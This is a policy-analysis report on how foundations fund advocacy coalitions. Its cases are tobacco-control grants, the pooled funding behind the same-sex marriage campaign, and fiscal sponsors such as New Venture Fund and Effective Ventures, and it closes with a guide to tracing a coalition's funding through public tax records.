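*Tobacco Control in Maine, 1979-2009*, a history of the state's campaigns, credits close cooperation among advocates and lobbying tailored to each campaign. By 2004 Maine was one of seven SmokeLess States with a law against smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars. The Maine Coalition on Smoking or Health then won a cigarette tax increase, according to *Maine Remains National Leader in Protecting Kids from Tobacco*, published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The Campaign is the renamed national center, so it was praising an ally in a movement that its own main funder had paid for.

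It is hard to say how much the grant contributed. Republicans and Democrats in Maine had been passing tobacco laws together since the late 1970s, long before the foundation arrived. The state's population is also so small that its politics work more like a large city's. An advocate there could probably get to know most of the legislators who mattered, which would be much harder in Texas.

Montana may be a better test, because it started with one of the lowest cigarette taxes in the country, at 18 cents a pack. The state's coalition supported a smoke-free ordinance that Helena passed in 2002 and helped organize the effort that raised the state tax to 70 cents. But Open Philanthropy objects that the foundation's accounts offer no evidence of how much the coalition contributed in Helena, or of what would have happened without it.

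### Did the grants change the laws?

By the foundation's own count, 35 of the states with grants raised their cigarette taxes during the program, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack. Ten passed laws on indoor smoking, and thirteen had new local rules that made it harder for minors to buy tobacco. Eight coalitions blocked preemption bills, which would have stopped cities from passing stricter rules than the state's.

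These numbers may overstate the program's effect, because it had coalitions in 48 states and almost any state law against smoking would count as a success. Many states were also short of money after the 2001 recession, and a cigarette tax is one of the easier taxes to raise.

In 2001 the foundation paid Chaloupka and his colleagues to find out what difference the coalitions made. According to *Tracking Tobacco Legislation* (Tworek, Sandoval and Chaloupka, 2010), the team studied news coverage, legislation and the strength of each state's tobacco-control organizations. Chaloupka, Tworek and colleagues presented the results at a public health conference in 2006. They had collected more than 40,000 newspaper articles about tobacco from 2002 and 2003 and coded each for content, prominence and tone, including which policies it favored. They had also sorted the tobacco bills from those years by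 subject. Surveys in 2000, 2002 and 2004 gave each state a score for its resources, programs and organization. The team then compared all this with each state's funding.

States with money for media work on a specific policy got more favorable coverage of that policy. Chaloupka and colleagues also reported "appreciable impacts on key policy outcomes." According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the foundation's final report on the program also linked support for the coalitions to more tobacco bills, stronger smoke-free laws, higher taxes and lower cigarette consumption.

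The main difficulty is telling whether the grants led to more laws or went to states that were already likely to pass them. A state with skilled advocates and a friendly legislature would probably write a better application, so it could end up with more money and more laws even if the money had no effect. Almost every state had a coalition, so there were hardly any without one to use as a comparison. The articles and bills also came from two years near the end of the program, so they can't show what the states were like before it started. Different people coded the same bills in the same way, which the researchers took as a sign that the method was valid, but this agreement doesn't show why legislators voted for a bill.

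The federal programs make the comparison even harder because some ran in the same states as SmokeLess States. *Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Programs, 1998*, a government map, marks where they overlapped. Sparks explains that researchers found lower consumption in states with more total spending on tobacco control, but had no data to show which program was responsible.

Chaloupka also had ties to the work he was evaluating. He had received grants from the foundation since 1993 and had briefed the coalitions, and his own research supported their main demand. These ties don't mean that his team coded the articles wrongly, but a foundation that wants to convince skeptics should pay someone without them to evaluate its work.

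The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation commissioned a broader review of its tobacco work in 2009. In its summary of the review, the foundation accepts that nobody can assign a fair share of the results to any one funder. Sparks argues that politicians rarely strengthen tobacco laws unless organized citizens demand it, so the coalitions must have mattered. This is plausible, and the grants probably helped some states pass laws earlier or make them stronger, but there is no good estimate of how many states or how much earlier.

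### Who was missing from the coalitions

The cancer, heart and lung associations did not really represent three different constituencies, since they all wanted to prevent disease and would usually have wanted the same law. The program's staff seem to have noticed the problem. *Creating an inclusive tobacco control coalition* (Freeman and Stanley, 2001) describes a talk two staff members gave at a 2001 conference about the lead agency's role and building coalitions.

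The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation later acknowledged that tobacco policies had been slow to reach poor people, communities of color, tribal nations and LGBT people, all groups with especially high rates of tobacco-related disease. A coalition without these groups may not notice what its bill leaves out. State law often doesn't apply on tribal land, so a coalition could win a statewide smoke-free workplace law that doesn't cover tribal casinos. Cigarette taxes take a larger share of a poor smoker's income. Chaloupka says that they also reduce smoking more among poor people, which is a good defense of the taxes on health grounds. But people who keep smoking still pay the tax, and an organization of poor people might have asked for some of the revenue to go to free treatment.

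The foundation responded with a program called Tobacco Policy Change, which ran from June 2004 to December 2010. It supported organizations in 33 states that had experience in advocacy, research, communications or community work, and asked them to form diverse local coalitions. Each coalition had to work on a policy backed by research. The program was a real attempt to add breadth, but it began in the same month that SmokeLess States ended, so the new groups joined after that larger program had set the movement's main goals and spent most of its money.

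More recently the foundation adopted a ten-year strategy to support organizations focused on the people tobacco harms most. The strategy covers Black, Native, Hispanic and Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, LGBT people, low-income people, and hard-hit regions, particularly in the South and Midwest. CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025) reports that, in the first half of the strategy, these organizations became more visible in the national movement and national groups became more aware of their communities' concerns. But small and grassroots organizations still had less access to funding and less say in how the movement used its resources.

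More than 20 years after SmokeLess States ended, the missing groups were more present in the movement but still had little control over its money. CCHE also warns that these communities often have more immediate concerns than tobacco. A tenants' group might reasonably care more about evictions than smoking in hallways. A foundation that wants the group to stay may have to pay for some work on evictions too, which is awkward if its grants cover only tobacco.

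### What happened when the money ended

In 2003 the foundation's new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down its tobacco programs and concentrate on obesity. SmokeLess States closed the following June, but the foundation's last grant in that series to the national center ran until 2007, and Tobacco Policy Change continued until 2010. In 2016 the foundation was still helping to release the yearly report on state tobacco spending, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

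The review that the foundation commissioned, published in 2011, has become the main evidence on what the coalitions left behind. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers concluded that the laws should last but that the grassroots coalitions tended to fade away once the funding ran out. They drew on grant reports, published research, smoking data and interviews with more than 50 people who knew the foundation's work. Their conclusion probably reflects the opinion of people who were there, since none of these sources is a count of which coalitions were still meeting.

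*Tobacco Control Policies in Tobacco-Growing States* describes rapid progress on smoke-free laws in those states after 2003. Tobacco companies had fallen out with tobacco farmers, and hotel and restaurant groups had stopped opposing the laws. Coalitions that had grown out of two earlier National Cancer Institute projects were still there to take advantage of these changes, which they could not have done if they had disbanded in 1999.

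But these coalitions had begun with federal money, which continued after the cancer institute's program ended in 1999. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took over the funding, and Sparks writes that each state could receive about $1 million a year for tobacco control. The coalitions in tobacco states may have lasted partly because a new funder replaced the old one. If so, they don't contradict the review, which was about coalitions whose money had run out.

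Coalitions that work to prevent drug use among young people give a rough idea of how fast coalitions can fade after their funding ends. *Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention* cites a study in Pennsylvania in which 10 percent of such coalitions closed immediately after losing funding, and a third had closed within four years. In other research it cites, most coalitions stayed active at first, but many had less money, lost their paid staff or ran fewer programs. A coalition can stay open for years without having anyone available to attend hearings.

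Some coalitions lose their purpose before their funding runs out. In 2005 a health foundation in Kansas City began supporting a local coalition seeking smoke-free ordinances. Within years, more than 95 percent of people in the metropolitan area lived in cities that had them. Grantmakers In Health's *Foundations' Roles in Addressing Tobacco Use* says that the area's tobacco coalitions then had an "identity crisis" because they had achieved their goal. But the same people may be needed again when a new product appears or a legislature tries to weaken the law.

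A foundation in Missouri moved more slowly, spending nine years on tobacco starting in 2004. It first gave local groups small programs and training, then enlisted those groups in regional and statewide advocacy. Grantmakers In Health reports that smoking fell faster in Missouri than in the country as a whole, and that the greatest gains were in policy. It doesn't say whether the local groups survived, but they at least had time to become useful to their towns before anyone asked them to lobby the state.

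A smoke-free law usually stays effective with little further effort, because customers and staff get used to clean air and complain when somebody lights up. A cigarette tax, however, loses value to inflation unless the legislature raises it again. A 50-cent increase from 2003 is now worth less than 30 cents in 2003 dollars.

Spending on prevention is the most fragile, because somebody has to defend it in every budget. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) reports that the states will spend $728.6 million on it this year, 22 percent of what the CDC recommends. Seventeen states spend less than a tenth of the recommended amount, and only Maine spends the full amount. In fiscal 2017, the states expected to collect $26.6 billion from tobacco taxes and the 1998 legal settlement with the industry, and to spend less than 2 percent of it on prevention.

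After the foundation pulled back, the share of adults who smoked leveled off between 2004 and 2009 and rose slightly at the end of that period, but by 2015 it had fallen to 15 percent, from 27 percent in 1994. It would be hard to attribute the pause to the end of SmokeLess States or the later decline to the program itself.

The coalitions that relied on federal support now have a problem much like the one the foundation's grantees had in 2004. According to the American Lung Association, on April 1, 2025, the federal government dismissed nearly all the staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had helped state programs. A coalition that has kept a few paid staff and its own members can ask its state legislature to make up the loss, but in states where the coalition has faded, the lung association may have to ask alone.

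## Pooling several funders behind one goal: the campaign for same-sex marriage

In March 2004 a handful of American foundations formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative, a pooled fund to win same-sex marriage one state at a time. Eleven years later the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that the Constitution guarantees same-sex couples the right to marry, and the collaborative shut down, as its members had agreed at the start. Unlike the state tobacco coalitions, which had one main foundation behind them, this campaign needed more than a dozen funders to agree on a plan, and some important donors never joined.

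### Pooled money, aligned money and political money

The early members included the Gill, Haas, Ford, Open Society and Bohnett foundations and Atlantic Philanthropies, according to *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018), a review that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018) counts 11 funders at first and 14 later, most of whom already knew one another. The funders agreed to try the arrangement for a few years and see whether the issue kept gaining ground, according to Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement*.

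The Proteus Fund, a charity that houses such projects, ran the pool and evaluated its grants. It met regularly with an executive committee and with all the members. Once a year the funders met with movement leaders, pollsters and grantees to set priorities, and they visited grantees in their home states. In its first year the pool made 19 grants, worth $935,000, to 17 organizations in ten states. After defeats in 2008 and 2009, the members became more selective and halved the number of states they funded work in. To get a grant, a state group then had to submit a poll showing enough support for same-sex marriage and a plan for educating the public.

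*Hearts & Minds* (2015), the funders' own retrospective, reports that the pool granted $20 million and that its members' total giving to the cause came to $153 million. Each member decided by itself how to give most of that total, which Proteus Fund's *History & Impact* calls "aligned funds." Atlantic Philanthropies' list of grants, *Proteus Fund*, shows only $100,000 for the pool in 2009 and the same amount in 2010.

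The two sums are easy to confuse. *Wealthy foundation aims to redefine religious freedom*, a critical article from Catholic News Agency, reports that the collaborative itself spent more than $153 million. Even as a total for the members, that figure is hard to interpret, because it exceeds the $120 million that Evan Wolfson, the movement's leading advocate, estimated the campaign received from all private donors. The members probably counted some broader work on gay rights. The pool did influence more money than it held. Paul Di Donato, its director from 2007, told Candid that a grant from it had become "a good housekeeping seal of approval," and he estimated that the pool had helped secure and direct another $10 million to $15 million.

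The pooled grants paid for charities' public education work. Much of the political money came through Tim Gill, who made his fortune in publishing software. He set up the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that could work on elections, and a network called OutGiving, whose members gave to candidates and ballot campaigns that the fund picked. In 2006 the fund opposed 70 candidates and 50 of them lost, though Democrats did well generally that year. In states with a ballot measure, the charities wound down their education work as election day approached, and 501(c)(4) groups and individual donors took over.

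In New York, the collaborative gave nearly $1.3 million to the charitable arm of a state group, the Empire State Pride Agenda. Gill spent $1 million in 2008 to help Democrats win the state Senate, but the Senate rejected a marriage bill the next year. He and his strategist then helped unseat three senators who had voted no, and the legislature passed the bill in 2011.

### Winning the states in order

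In November 2004, voters in 11 states banned same-sex marriage, with an average of 70 percent of the vote. Some gay rights groups were ready to retreat. In February 2005, the collaborative's funders met the leading groups at the Gill Foundation's offices in Denver. According to a magazine profile that Soskis quotes, a foundation official shut the doors and told the groups' leaders that nobody would leave without a plan.

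By June a working group had written a plan known as 10-10-10-20. Ten states would have marriage, ten civil unions, and ten some lesser recognition, such as domestic partnerships. In the other twenty, the movement would try to shift public opinion. Lawyers would start in states where the courts were friendly and voters could not easily overturn a ruling. The movement would ask Congress or the federal courts for a national right only after enough victories. The planners feared that an early national case would provoke a constitutional ban or end in a Supreme Court defeat, as a challenge to sodomy laws had in 1986.

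Wolfson's organization, Freedom to Marry, came to coordinate the campaign. The Haas Fund had first offered it a $10 million matching grant, but Wolfson could not find donors to match it, so Haas gave $2.5 million instead. Until 2009 the group raised at most about $1.5 million a year. It eventually raised nearly $60 million, over three quarters of it from 2011 on, and passed some of the money to state groups. The Advocate's *Freedom to Marry Pours $3 Million into State Marriage Battles* (2012) reports that Republican donors gave more than a third of the first $3 million the group raised for the 2012 ballot campaigns.

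Other donors ignored the sequence. In 2009 the American Foundation for Equal Rights, a new group with money from Hollywood, challenged California's ban on same-sex marriage in federal court. Nine gay rights groups publicly opposed a federal lawsuit, and Gill called the plan naive at a fundraising event. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on a technical ground, which restored same-sex marriage only in California. The same month it struck down part of the federal Defense of Marriage Act in a separate case. A private lawyer had taken that case without a fee after leading groups told her client it was the wrong time to sue. The state victories still mattered, because Justice Kennedy cited them in the majority opinion.

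### From rights to love and commitment

In May 2008 California's highest court legalized same-sex marriage, and in November voters overruled it by passing Proposition 8 with 52 percent of the vote. Opponents of the measure had raised more than $44 million and supporters $39 million, although much of the opponents' money arrived late. More money alone would probably not have defeated the measure.

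Some funders already suspected that the message was wrong. In a 2005 study funded by the Gill Foundation, 57 percent of respondents thought gay Americans did not share their basic values. From 2006 the collaborative and its members paid for long interviews, focus groups and test advertisements in California. After Proposition 8, Thalia Zepatos of Freedom to Marry and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 sets of data from state campaigns. According to *Our Impact*, the think tank Third Way's account of its part in the research, they found that advocates had been talking about "the 1,138 federal rights" that come with marriage, while voters associated marriage with commitment and fidelity.

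The new campaigns therefore talked about love and commitment. Their best messengers were relatives of gay people who could explain how they had changed their minds. The researchers gave state campaigns their drafts and transcripts, and the campaigns found local people to tell such stories, as HuffPost's *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon* recounts.

In an early test, support for same-sex marriage in a Southern California county rose by 11 points after a week of an advertisement that encouraged empathy with gay couples, while support in a comparison county stayed flat. The test county later became the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. But the advertisement was tested in only one county for one week, and that county may have been more supportive to begin with.

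In 2012 the movement won ballot measures in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington, after losing in more than thirty states. The strongest evidence in the evaluation commissioned by the collaborative came from Maine, where the pool had spent $1.6 million. Support for same-sex marriage there rose from 47 percent in November 2009 to 53 percent in June 2011, before the ballot campaign began, and stayed at about that level until the vote.

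Support was also rising nationally. Soskis and Candid cite polls showing 42 percent support in 2010 and 57 percent in 2015, a rise of about three points a year. At that rate, Maine would have gained nearly five of its six points from the national trend alone. The comparison is rough, because the polls differ and the campaign itself contributed to the national rise, but it makes a large effect specific to Maine unlikely.

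Several other things changed in 2012. Supporters outraised opponents by about three to one, according to the Human Rights Campaign, a national gay rights group. Political Research Associates (2013) found that opponents had dropped the message that worked in their earlier campaigns. President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage that May, and polls showed support among Black voters rising by as much as 10 points. This may have decided the vote in Maryland, where the campaign had not met Freedom to Marry's benchmarks and won without its money. In Washington State, the campaign credited its public education advertising with one to three points, but it won by more than seven. The new message probably helped, and a few points could have decided the vote in a closer state, but nobody has isolated its effect.

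### Did marriage crowd out other causes?

Some gay and lesbian activists never wanted this goal because they considered marriage a conventional, patriarchal institution that their movement should reject. Others put protection at work and physical safety first. Some critics also complain that rich donors chose a cause that suited people like themselves. A researcher at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy wrote that "the least marginalized representatives of the LGBTQ community" had largely led the movement, by which he meant white, well-educated men who were not transgender. On this view, the money and attention that went to weddings should have gone to HIV, poverty, job discrimination and transgender rights.

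The figures for foundation grants don't show that the marriage campaign drew money away from other LGBTQ causes. *Funders for LGBTQ Issues' Latest Grantmaking Report*, an Inside Philanthropy article, puts marriage and civil unions at 3.8 percent of LGBTQ grants in 2003 and 11 percent in 2004. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors to Gay Causes Consider Their Next Steps* (2014) also gives 11 percent for 2012. Total grants rose from $32.1 million in 2003 to $121.4 million in 2012, so grants for everything except marriage grew from about $31 million to $108 million. Funding for those causes might have grown faster without the marriage campaign, but many of the campaign's donors would not have paid for them. A Republican hedge fund manager with a gay son, for example, had a personal reason to back marriage and perhaps none to fund a needle exchange.

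The critics are right that some groups received little. Foundation grants for transgender communities reached a record $12.9 million in 2014, according to Funders for LGBTQ Issues' *Funding for LGBTQ Issues Reaches Record High*. Work on same-sex marriage had received slightly more in 2012.

The goal also came from outside the foundations. In 1990 three Hawaii couples decided to challenge their state's marriage ban, and both the American Civil Liberties Union and the gay rights group Lambda Legal declined the case. Small local donations paid for the lawsuit, and a lawyer worked at half his usual rate. When the state's supreme court sided with the couples in 1993, national groups took up marriage, years before any large foundation did. But when some of those groups wanted to drop the issue after the defeats of 2004, the funders made it much harder for them to do so.

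Wolfson argued that marriage would be a gateway to other rights. The results have been mixed. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Close Up Shop and Go Elsewhere* reports that in 2016, 28 states still did not explicitly protect LGBT people from discrimination, and legislators introduced more than 200 hostile bills. In 2020, the Supreme Court extended federal job protections to gay and transgender workers.

### What happened to the groups after 2015

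Freedom to Marry closed its offices within months of the ruling, and the collaborative wound down in 2016. The Advocate (2015) noted that conservative donors generally prefer a campaign that ends when it succeeds to a permanent institution. The promise to close may therefore have helped Freedom to Marry attract Republicans, who broadened the coalition. But closing also removed the campaign's best fundraiser just as state groups lost their most popular cause.

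Some state groups suffered badly. The Empire State Pride Agenda announced in December 2015 that it would close (Washington Blade, 2016). Equality Maryland, whose state had voted for same-sex marriage in 2012, let its director go and said donations had "dropped significantly after securing marriage equality" (quoted in Charing, 2015). MPR News' *2016 has been a mixed bag for LGBT politics* (2016) reports that some organizations central to the victory risked losing a quarter to a third of their funding.

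The totals are less alarming. Equality Federation's *The Top 9 Funders of the State-Based LGBTQ Movement & More* reports that the combined budgets of its member groups fell from $25.6 million in 2014 to $23.7 million in 2015, but the median budget rose from $222,200 to $343,000. This suggests that the cuts fell mostly on larger groups, some of which had probably just finished campaigns. Combined budgets rose to $24.8 million in 2016, according to Equality Federation's *2016 State of the States Part 2*, though that figure covers a slightly different set of groups.

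Foundation giving to LGBTQ causes passed $200 million for the first time in 2016, according to *2016 Resource Tracking Report* (Wallace, Maulbeck and Kan, 2018). Yet *2016 Tracking Report* (Funders for LGBTQ Issues, 2018) shows that state and local grants fell in 28 states and the District of Columbia. A group in one of those states could face a hostile bill with fewer staff than it had the year before.

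### Rules for a funder collaborative

Suppose four foundations want to pool $2 million a year for a campaign to replace lead pipes, with one giving $1.4 million and the others $200,000 each. They could start with a three-year trial, as the marriage funders did, and admit any funder that accepts the goal and contributes a modest minimum. Funders who already know one another will find it easier to agree, but they may also know the same grantees, so at least one early member should come from outside their circle, perhaps a local foundation that already funds tenant groups.

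Candid and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors describe the marriage funders' committee and meetings but give no voting formula. With one vote per dollar, the largest lead-pipe funder would decide everything. If each foundation had one vote, the other three could spend the largest funder's money over its objections, and it would probably leave. Each grant could instead require a majority of both the members and the money, so the large funder would have a veto but would still have to persuade two others. The members should also publish their criteria for grants, as the marriage funders did when they asked states for a poll and a plan.

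Members need to be able to disagree without quitting. The Bohnett Foundation belonged to the marriage collaborative and also became the largest funder of the California lawsuit that Gill and most of the movement opposed. A lead-pipe funder that thinks the coalition should sue now should be free to pay for the lawsuit on its own, provided it tells the other members. This freedom also protects applicants. If other donors treat a grant from the pool as a seal of approval, a rejection can scare them off, so members should remain willing to hear from groups the pool has turned down.

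The four should write down at the start what will close the pool. The campaign fund could close when the governor signs the lead-pipe bill, and the members could set aside $200,000 a year until the law's deadline so that the tenants' league and the parents' group can monitor the water companies.

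## Fiscal sponsors and other organizations that pass money on

Foundation money often passes through one or two other organizations before it reaches a coalition. The *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Social Impact Commons and National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, 2023) counted 12,184 sponsored projects in the United States, with $2.6 billion in total funding, among the sponsors that took part. Most of these arrangements are ordinary administration, but they affect who employs a coalition's staff and how much outsiders can learn about its donors.

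### Four ways to pass money on

*What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, notes that fiscal sponsorship has no single legal definition. Two forms are common. In one, comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes a program of the sponsor, which takes legal responsibility for its activities and employees, according to the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors. If the lead-pipe coalition set up its secretariat, the small staff that coordinates the members, this way, the secretariat might have an office, a logo and a director, but it would legally be part of the sponsor and file no tax return of its own.

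In a pre-approved grant relationship, the secretariat stays a separate entity. It applies to the sponsor, which vets it and signs a grant agreement, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* explains. Donors then give to the sponsor, which makes grants to the secretariat. This form reveals more because the secretariat can appear by name in the sponsor's list of grants.

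With either form, the sponsor must keep real control over the money. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Fiscal Sponsorship* warns sponsors against acting as a "mere conduit." A sponsor that lets a project spend charitable money on something non-charitable could lose its tax exemption, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

A regranting fund chooses the recipients itself, as ClimateWorks did on a large scale. Such a fund's tax return lists its larger grants but doesn't connect any of them to a particular donor.

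A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants from the account years later. The charity legally owns the money, so its name appears on the grant instead of the donor's. For example, Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc*, a profile built from tax filings, lists $75 million in grants to Effective Ventures between 2022 and 2024. About $45 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds for many people, and the profile can't show who recommended those grants.

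### Following $1 million to a secretariat

Say a foundation gives $1 million to a regranting intermediary to support the lead-pipe coalition. The intermediary keeps 5 percent and passes $950,000 to a charity that hosts the secretariat under comprehensive sponsorship. Most sponsors charge 5 to 10 percent, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*, while Paris (2025) gives a range of about 7 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, the sponsor takes $95,000, leaving the secretariat $855,000 to spend. The secretariat gives $200,000 of this to the charity that receives money for the tenants' league.

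Public charities file a yearly return called Form 990, and private foundations file a version called Form 990-PF. Here is what they would show:

| Transfer | Amount | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation to intermediary | $1,000,000 | The foundation's return names the intermediary and gives a short purpose |
| Intermediary to sponsor | $950,000 | The intermediary's return names the sponsor, but not the foundation |
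| Sponsor to secretariat | $855,000 | Nothing, because the money stays inside one charity |
| Secretariat to tenants' charity | $200,000 | The sponsor's return shows a grant from the sponsor, and need not mention the secretariat |

Charities report their large donors to the IRS, but the public copy leaves out the names. The tenants could therefore look up their own grant and find only the sponsor. If the $1 million had started in a donor-advised fund, even the first line of the table would name a charity instead of the donor. With a pre-approved grant relationship, the third line would be visible as a grant to the secretariat.

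The two fees come to $145,000, or 14.5 percent. That isn't necessarily waste, since an independent secretariat would have to pay for its own payroll, audit, insurance and legal advice. But the foundation should ask what the intermediary adds. If it already knows it wants to fund this coalition, it could pay the sponsor directly and save $50,000.

### Why coalitions want a host

A new charity has to incorporate, apply to the IRS and find a board before it can do much. An existing fiscal sponsor can accept a grant and hire a coordinator far sooner, which matters when a legislative session is about to start. Many small groups also don't need a permanent organization. Demand seems to be growing, since 71 percent of the sponsors in a survey reported an increase, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*.

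A neutral host can also prevent conflict among the members. If the law center employed the coordinator, the tenants would reasonably suspect that she favored the law center. An outside charity has less interest in the rent clause. Similarly, the Proteus Fund could house the marriage funders' pool without being one of the large donors. The host's insurance and lawyers can also protect volunteers, for example if a water company threatens to sue the parents' group over its test results.

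In exchange for these advantages, the coalition gives up some control of its own staff. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the coordinator is the host's employee, so the ten member groups cannot legally dismiss her by vote. The groups can ask the host to agree in writing to consult their steering committee on hiring and budgets, and to let the project move elsewhere with its money. But the host can't promise to obey the committee in everything, because it would then no longer control the charitable funds it is responsible for.

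### New Venture Fund, Sixteen Thirty Fund and the end of Arabella

The New Venture Fund is a charity in Washington that hosts more than 100 projects. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $662 million in revenue, 732 employees and a board of seven. The fund's largest program, at $293 million, is "civil rights, social action, and advocacy," but the program description names none of its projects. The five highest-paid staff have titles such as "project director" that don't name the project.

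If three members of a coalition are projects of the same host organization, they are legally one organization with one board, even if they speak for different constituencies. A legislator who receives letters from all three might want to know that this board can close any of them.

Projects with the same fiscal sponsor also share its lobbying allowance. The New Venture Fund reported $2.7 million in lobbying fees for 2024, well over the $1 million ceiling under section 501(h), so it probably relies on the older "substantial part" test. The fees were about 0.4% of its $723 million in expenses.

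The Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4), was legally separate from the New Venture Fund, but both used Arabella Advisors for administration. Arabella's other large clients included the Hopewell and Windward funds. The New Venture Fund paid Arabella $21.5 million in 2024 and listed Arabella's office as the location of its books. Tides, an older network in San Francisco, has also combined grantmaking with hosting projects. Its Tides Center commissioned the first national survey of fiscal sponsors in 2006, according to the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Field Scan 2023 Report* (2023).

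Republicans in Congress held hearings on Arabella's ties to liberal funders, and the attorney general of Washington, D.C., investigated claims that it had broken nonprofit tax law. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025) reports that the attorney general found the claims baseless in 2024. The controversy still led the Gates Foundation, a major funder, to end its 16-year relationship with Arabella in June 2025. Arabella had administered $450 million of the foundation's money. Some nonprofits then distanced themselves from Arabella to protect their own relationships with Gates. Even a children's literacy project that had done nothing political could have been affected.

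Arabella announced in November 2025 that it was closing. A new company, Sunflower Services, bought the part that did administration for nonprofits and planned to take on about 243 of Arabella's staff. The New Venture Fund was the lead investor, with backing from Hopewell and Windward. A private investor had owned most of Arabella since 2020, and Georgetown Business for Impact describes pressure on the firm to produce strong financial as well as social returns. The hosts now own the company that serves them, which should reduce that pressure, but the change doesn't make the projects more independent. The hosts still share a back office, and the New Venture Fund's board chair also became chair of Sunflower.

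### When the host fails

Open Collective Foundation hosted more than 600 groups, many of them small. On February 28, 2024, it told them it was closing. It gave them until March 15 to receive donations, until June 30 to keep employees and until September 30 to spend or move their money. A group expecting a large grant in April had about two weeks to find another sponsor to receive it.

Strode (2024), in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, told users that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to cope. The foundation reported no fraud, but its income did not cover the complicated services it offered and the fees it paid for its software. One user replied that his organization would gladly have paid 20 percent. Acuay and Westdijk (2024), in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors*, reported that by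 October many groups had found new sponsors or become charities themselves, but many others "had to cease operations." They did not say how many groups were in either category.

Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, hosted projects from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of its donors was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Effective Ventures' chief executive announced in *EV updates* that the charities had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

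Effective Ventures said that all of the settlement came from FTX money or from donors who had agreed to this use, not from gifts to other projects. A law firm it hired to investigate found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Britain's charity regulator also opened an inquiry and found weaknesses in governance, but it concluded that the trustees had tried to fix them promptly, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

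In late 2023, the trustees decided that all of the projects had to become independent organizations, which they expected to take one or two years. Open Philanthropy paid $460,000 to the British charity and $990,000 to the American one for the departure of one project, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) show that some projects had not yet left in June 2025 and that the charity expected to close in "2026 or beyond."

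A host can be more fragile than it looks. The same accounts show that the British charity had £17.8 million in net funds, but most of that was restricted to particular purposes or tied up in a manor house it was trying to sell. Its free reserves were £62,563, and a year earlier they had been negative. A coalition choosing a host should check its free reserves as well as its fee, and ask for the right to take the coalition's money elsewhere on reasonable notice.

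### Hosts and regrantors in AI safety

Several AI safety organizations began inside Effective Ventures or used it to receive money. These are some of the main links in the public record:

| Organization | Role | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (UK) | Host, closing | It housed the Centre for the Governance of AI until November 2024, the research group Forethought until February 2025 and the careers service 80,000 Hours until March 2025 |
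| Effective Ventures (US) | Host, with its projects leaving | In the year to June 2024, its highest-paid staff worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the grantmaker Longview and the research group Truthful AI |
| EA Funds | Regrantor | It operated inside Effective Ventures and planned to leave as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant recommendations for donors | Its records can name the donor, the project and the charity that receives the money |

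The American payroll comes from *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax returns. It shows a grantmaker, a research group and a community organizer within one charity, although their websites would have looked separate. The older returns also list Bankman-Fried as an officer or director in several years up to 2018. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar, gives July 2025 as the target date for the two groups to leave the charity together.

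Funders' own records can be clearer than tax returns. Longterm Wiki's *General Support for The Events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism* copies a 2025 entry from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $117,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to support the Centre for Effective Altruism. The entry lists Effective Ventures in the US as the receiving charity. A computer program made this copy, so anyone relying on it should check the fund's own list.

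The breakup of Effective Ventures should make the field easier to trace, because each project that leaves has to report under its own name. New projects will also have one fewer host to choose from, since the British charity doesn't plan to sponsor any more.

### How to reconstruct a coalition's funding

An outsider with a few days and no special access can usually learn a good deal:

1. Find the legal entity behind each member and the secretariat. The donation page, privacy policy or job advertisements may say "a project of Tides" or something similar. A project under comprehensive sponsorship uses its sponsor's tax number.
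2. Read each entity's latest return in ProPublica's database, or its accounts at Companies House or the Charity Commission if it is British. List the directors, top staff, main contractors and address, and see which members share them.
3. Search other organizations' returns for grants to the host. Then check foundations' grant databases, which may name the project as well. Open Philanthropy's entries for Effective Ventures, for example, say that the money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism.
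4. Match the amounts and dates, allowing for fees, and count each dollar once. Adding up every grant in the lead-pipe example would give $2.15 million, although the foundation gave only $1 million.
5. Ask the coalition who employs its coordinator and who paid for the grants that remain unexplained.

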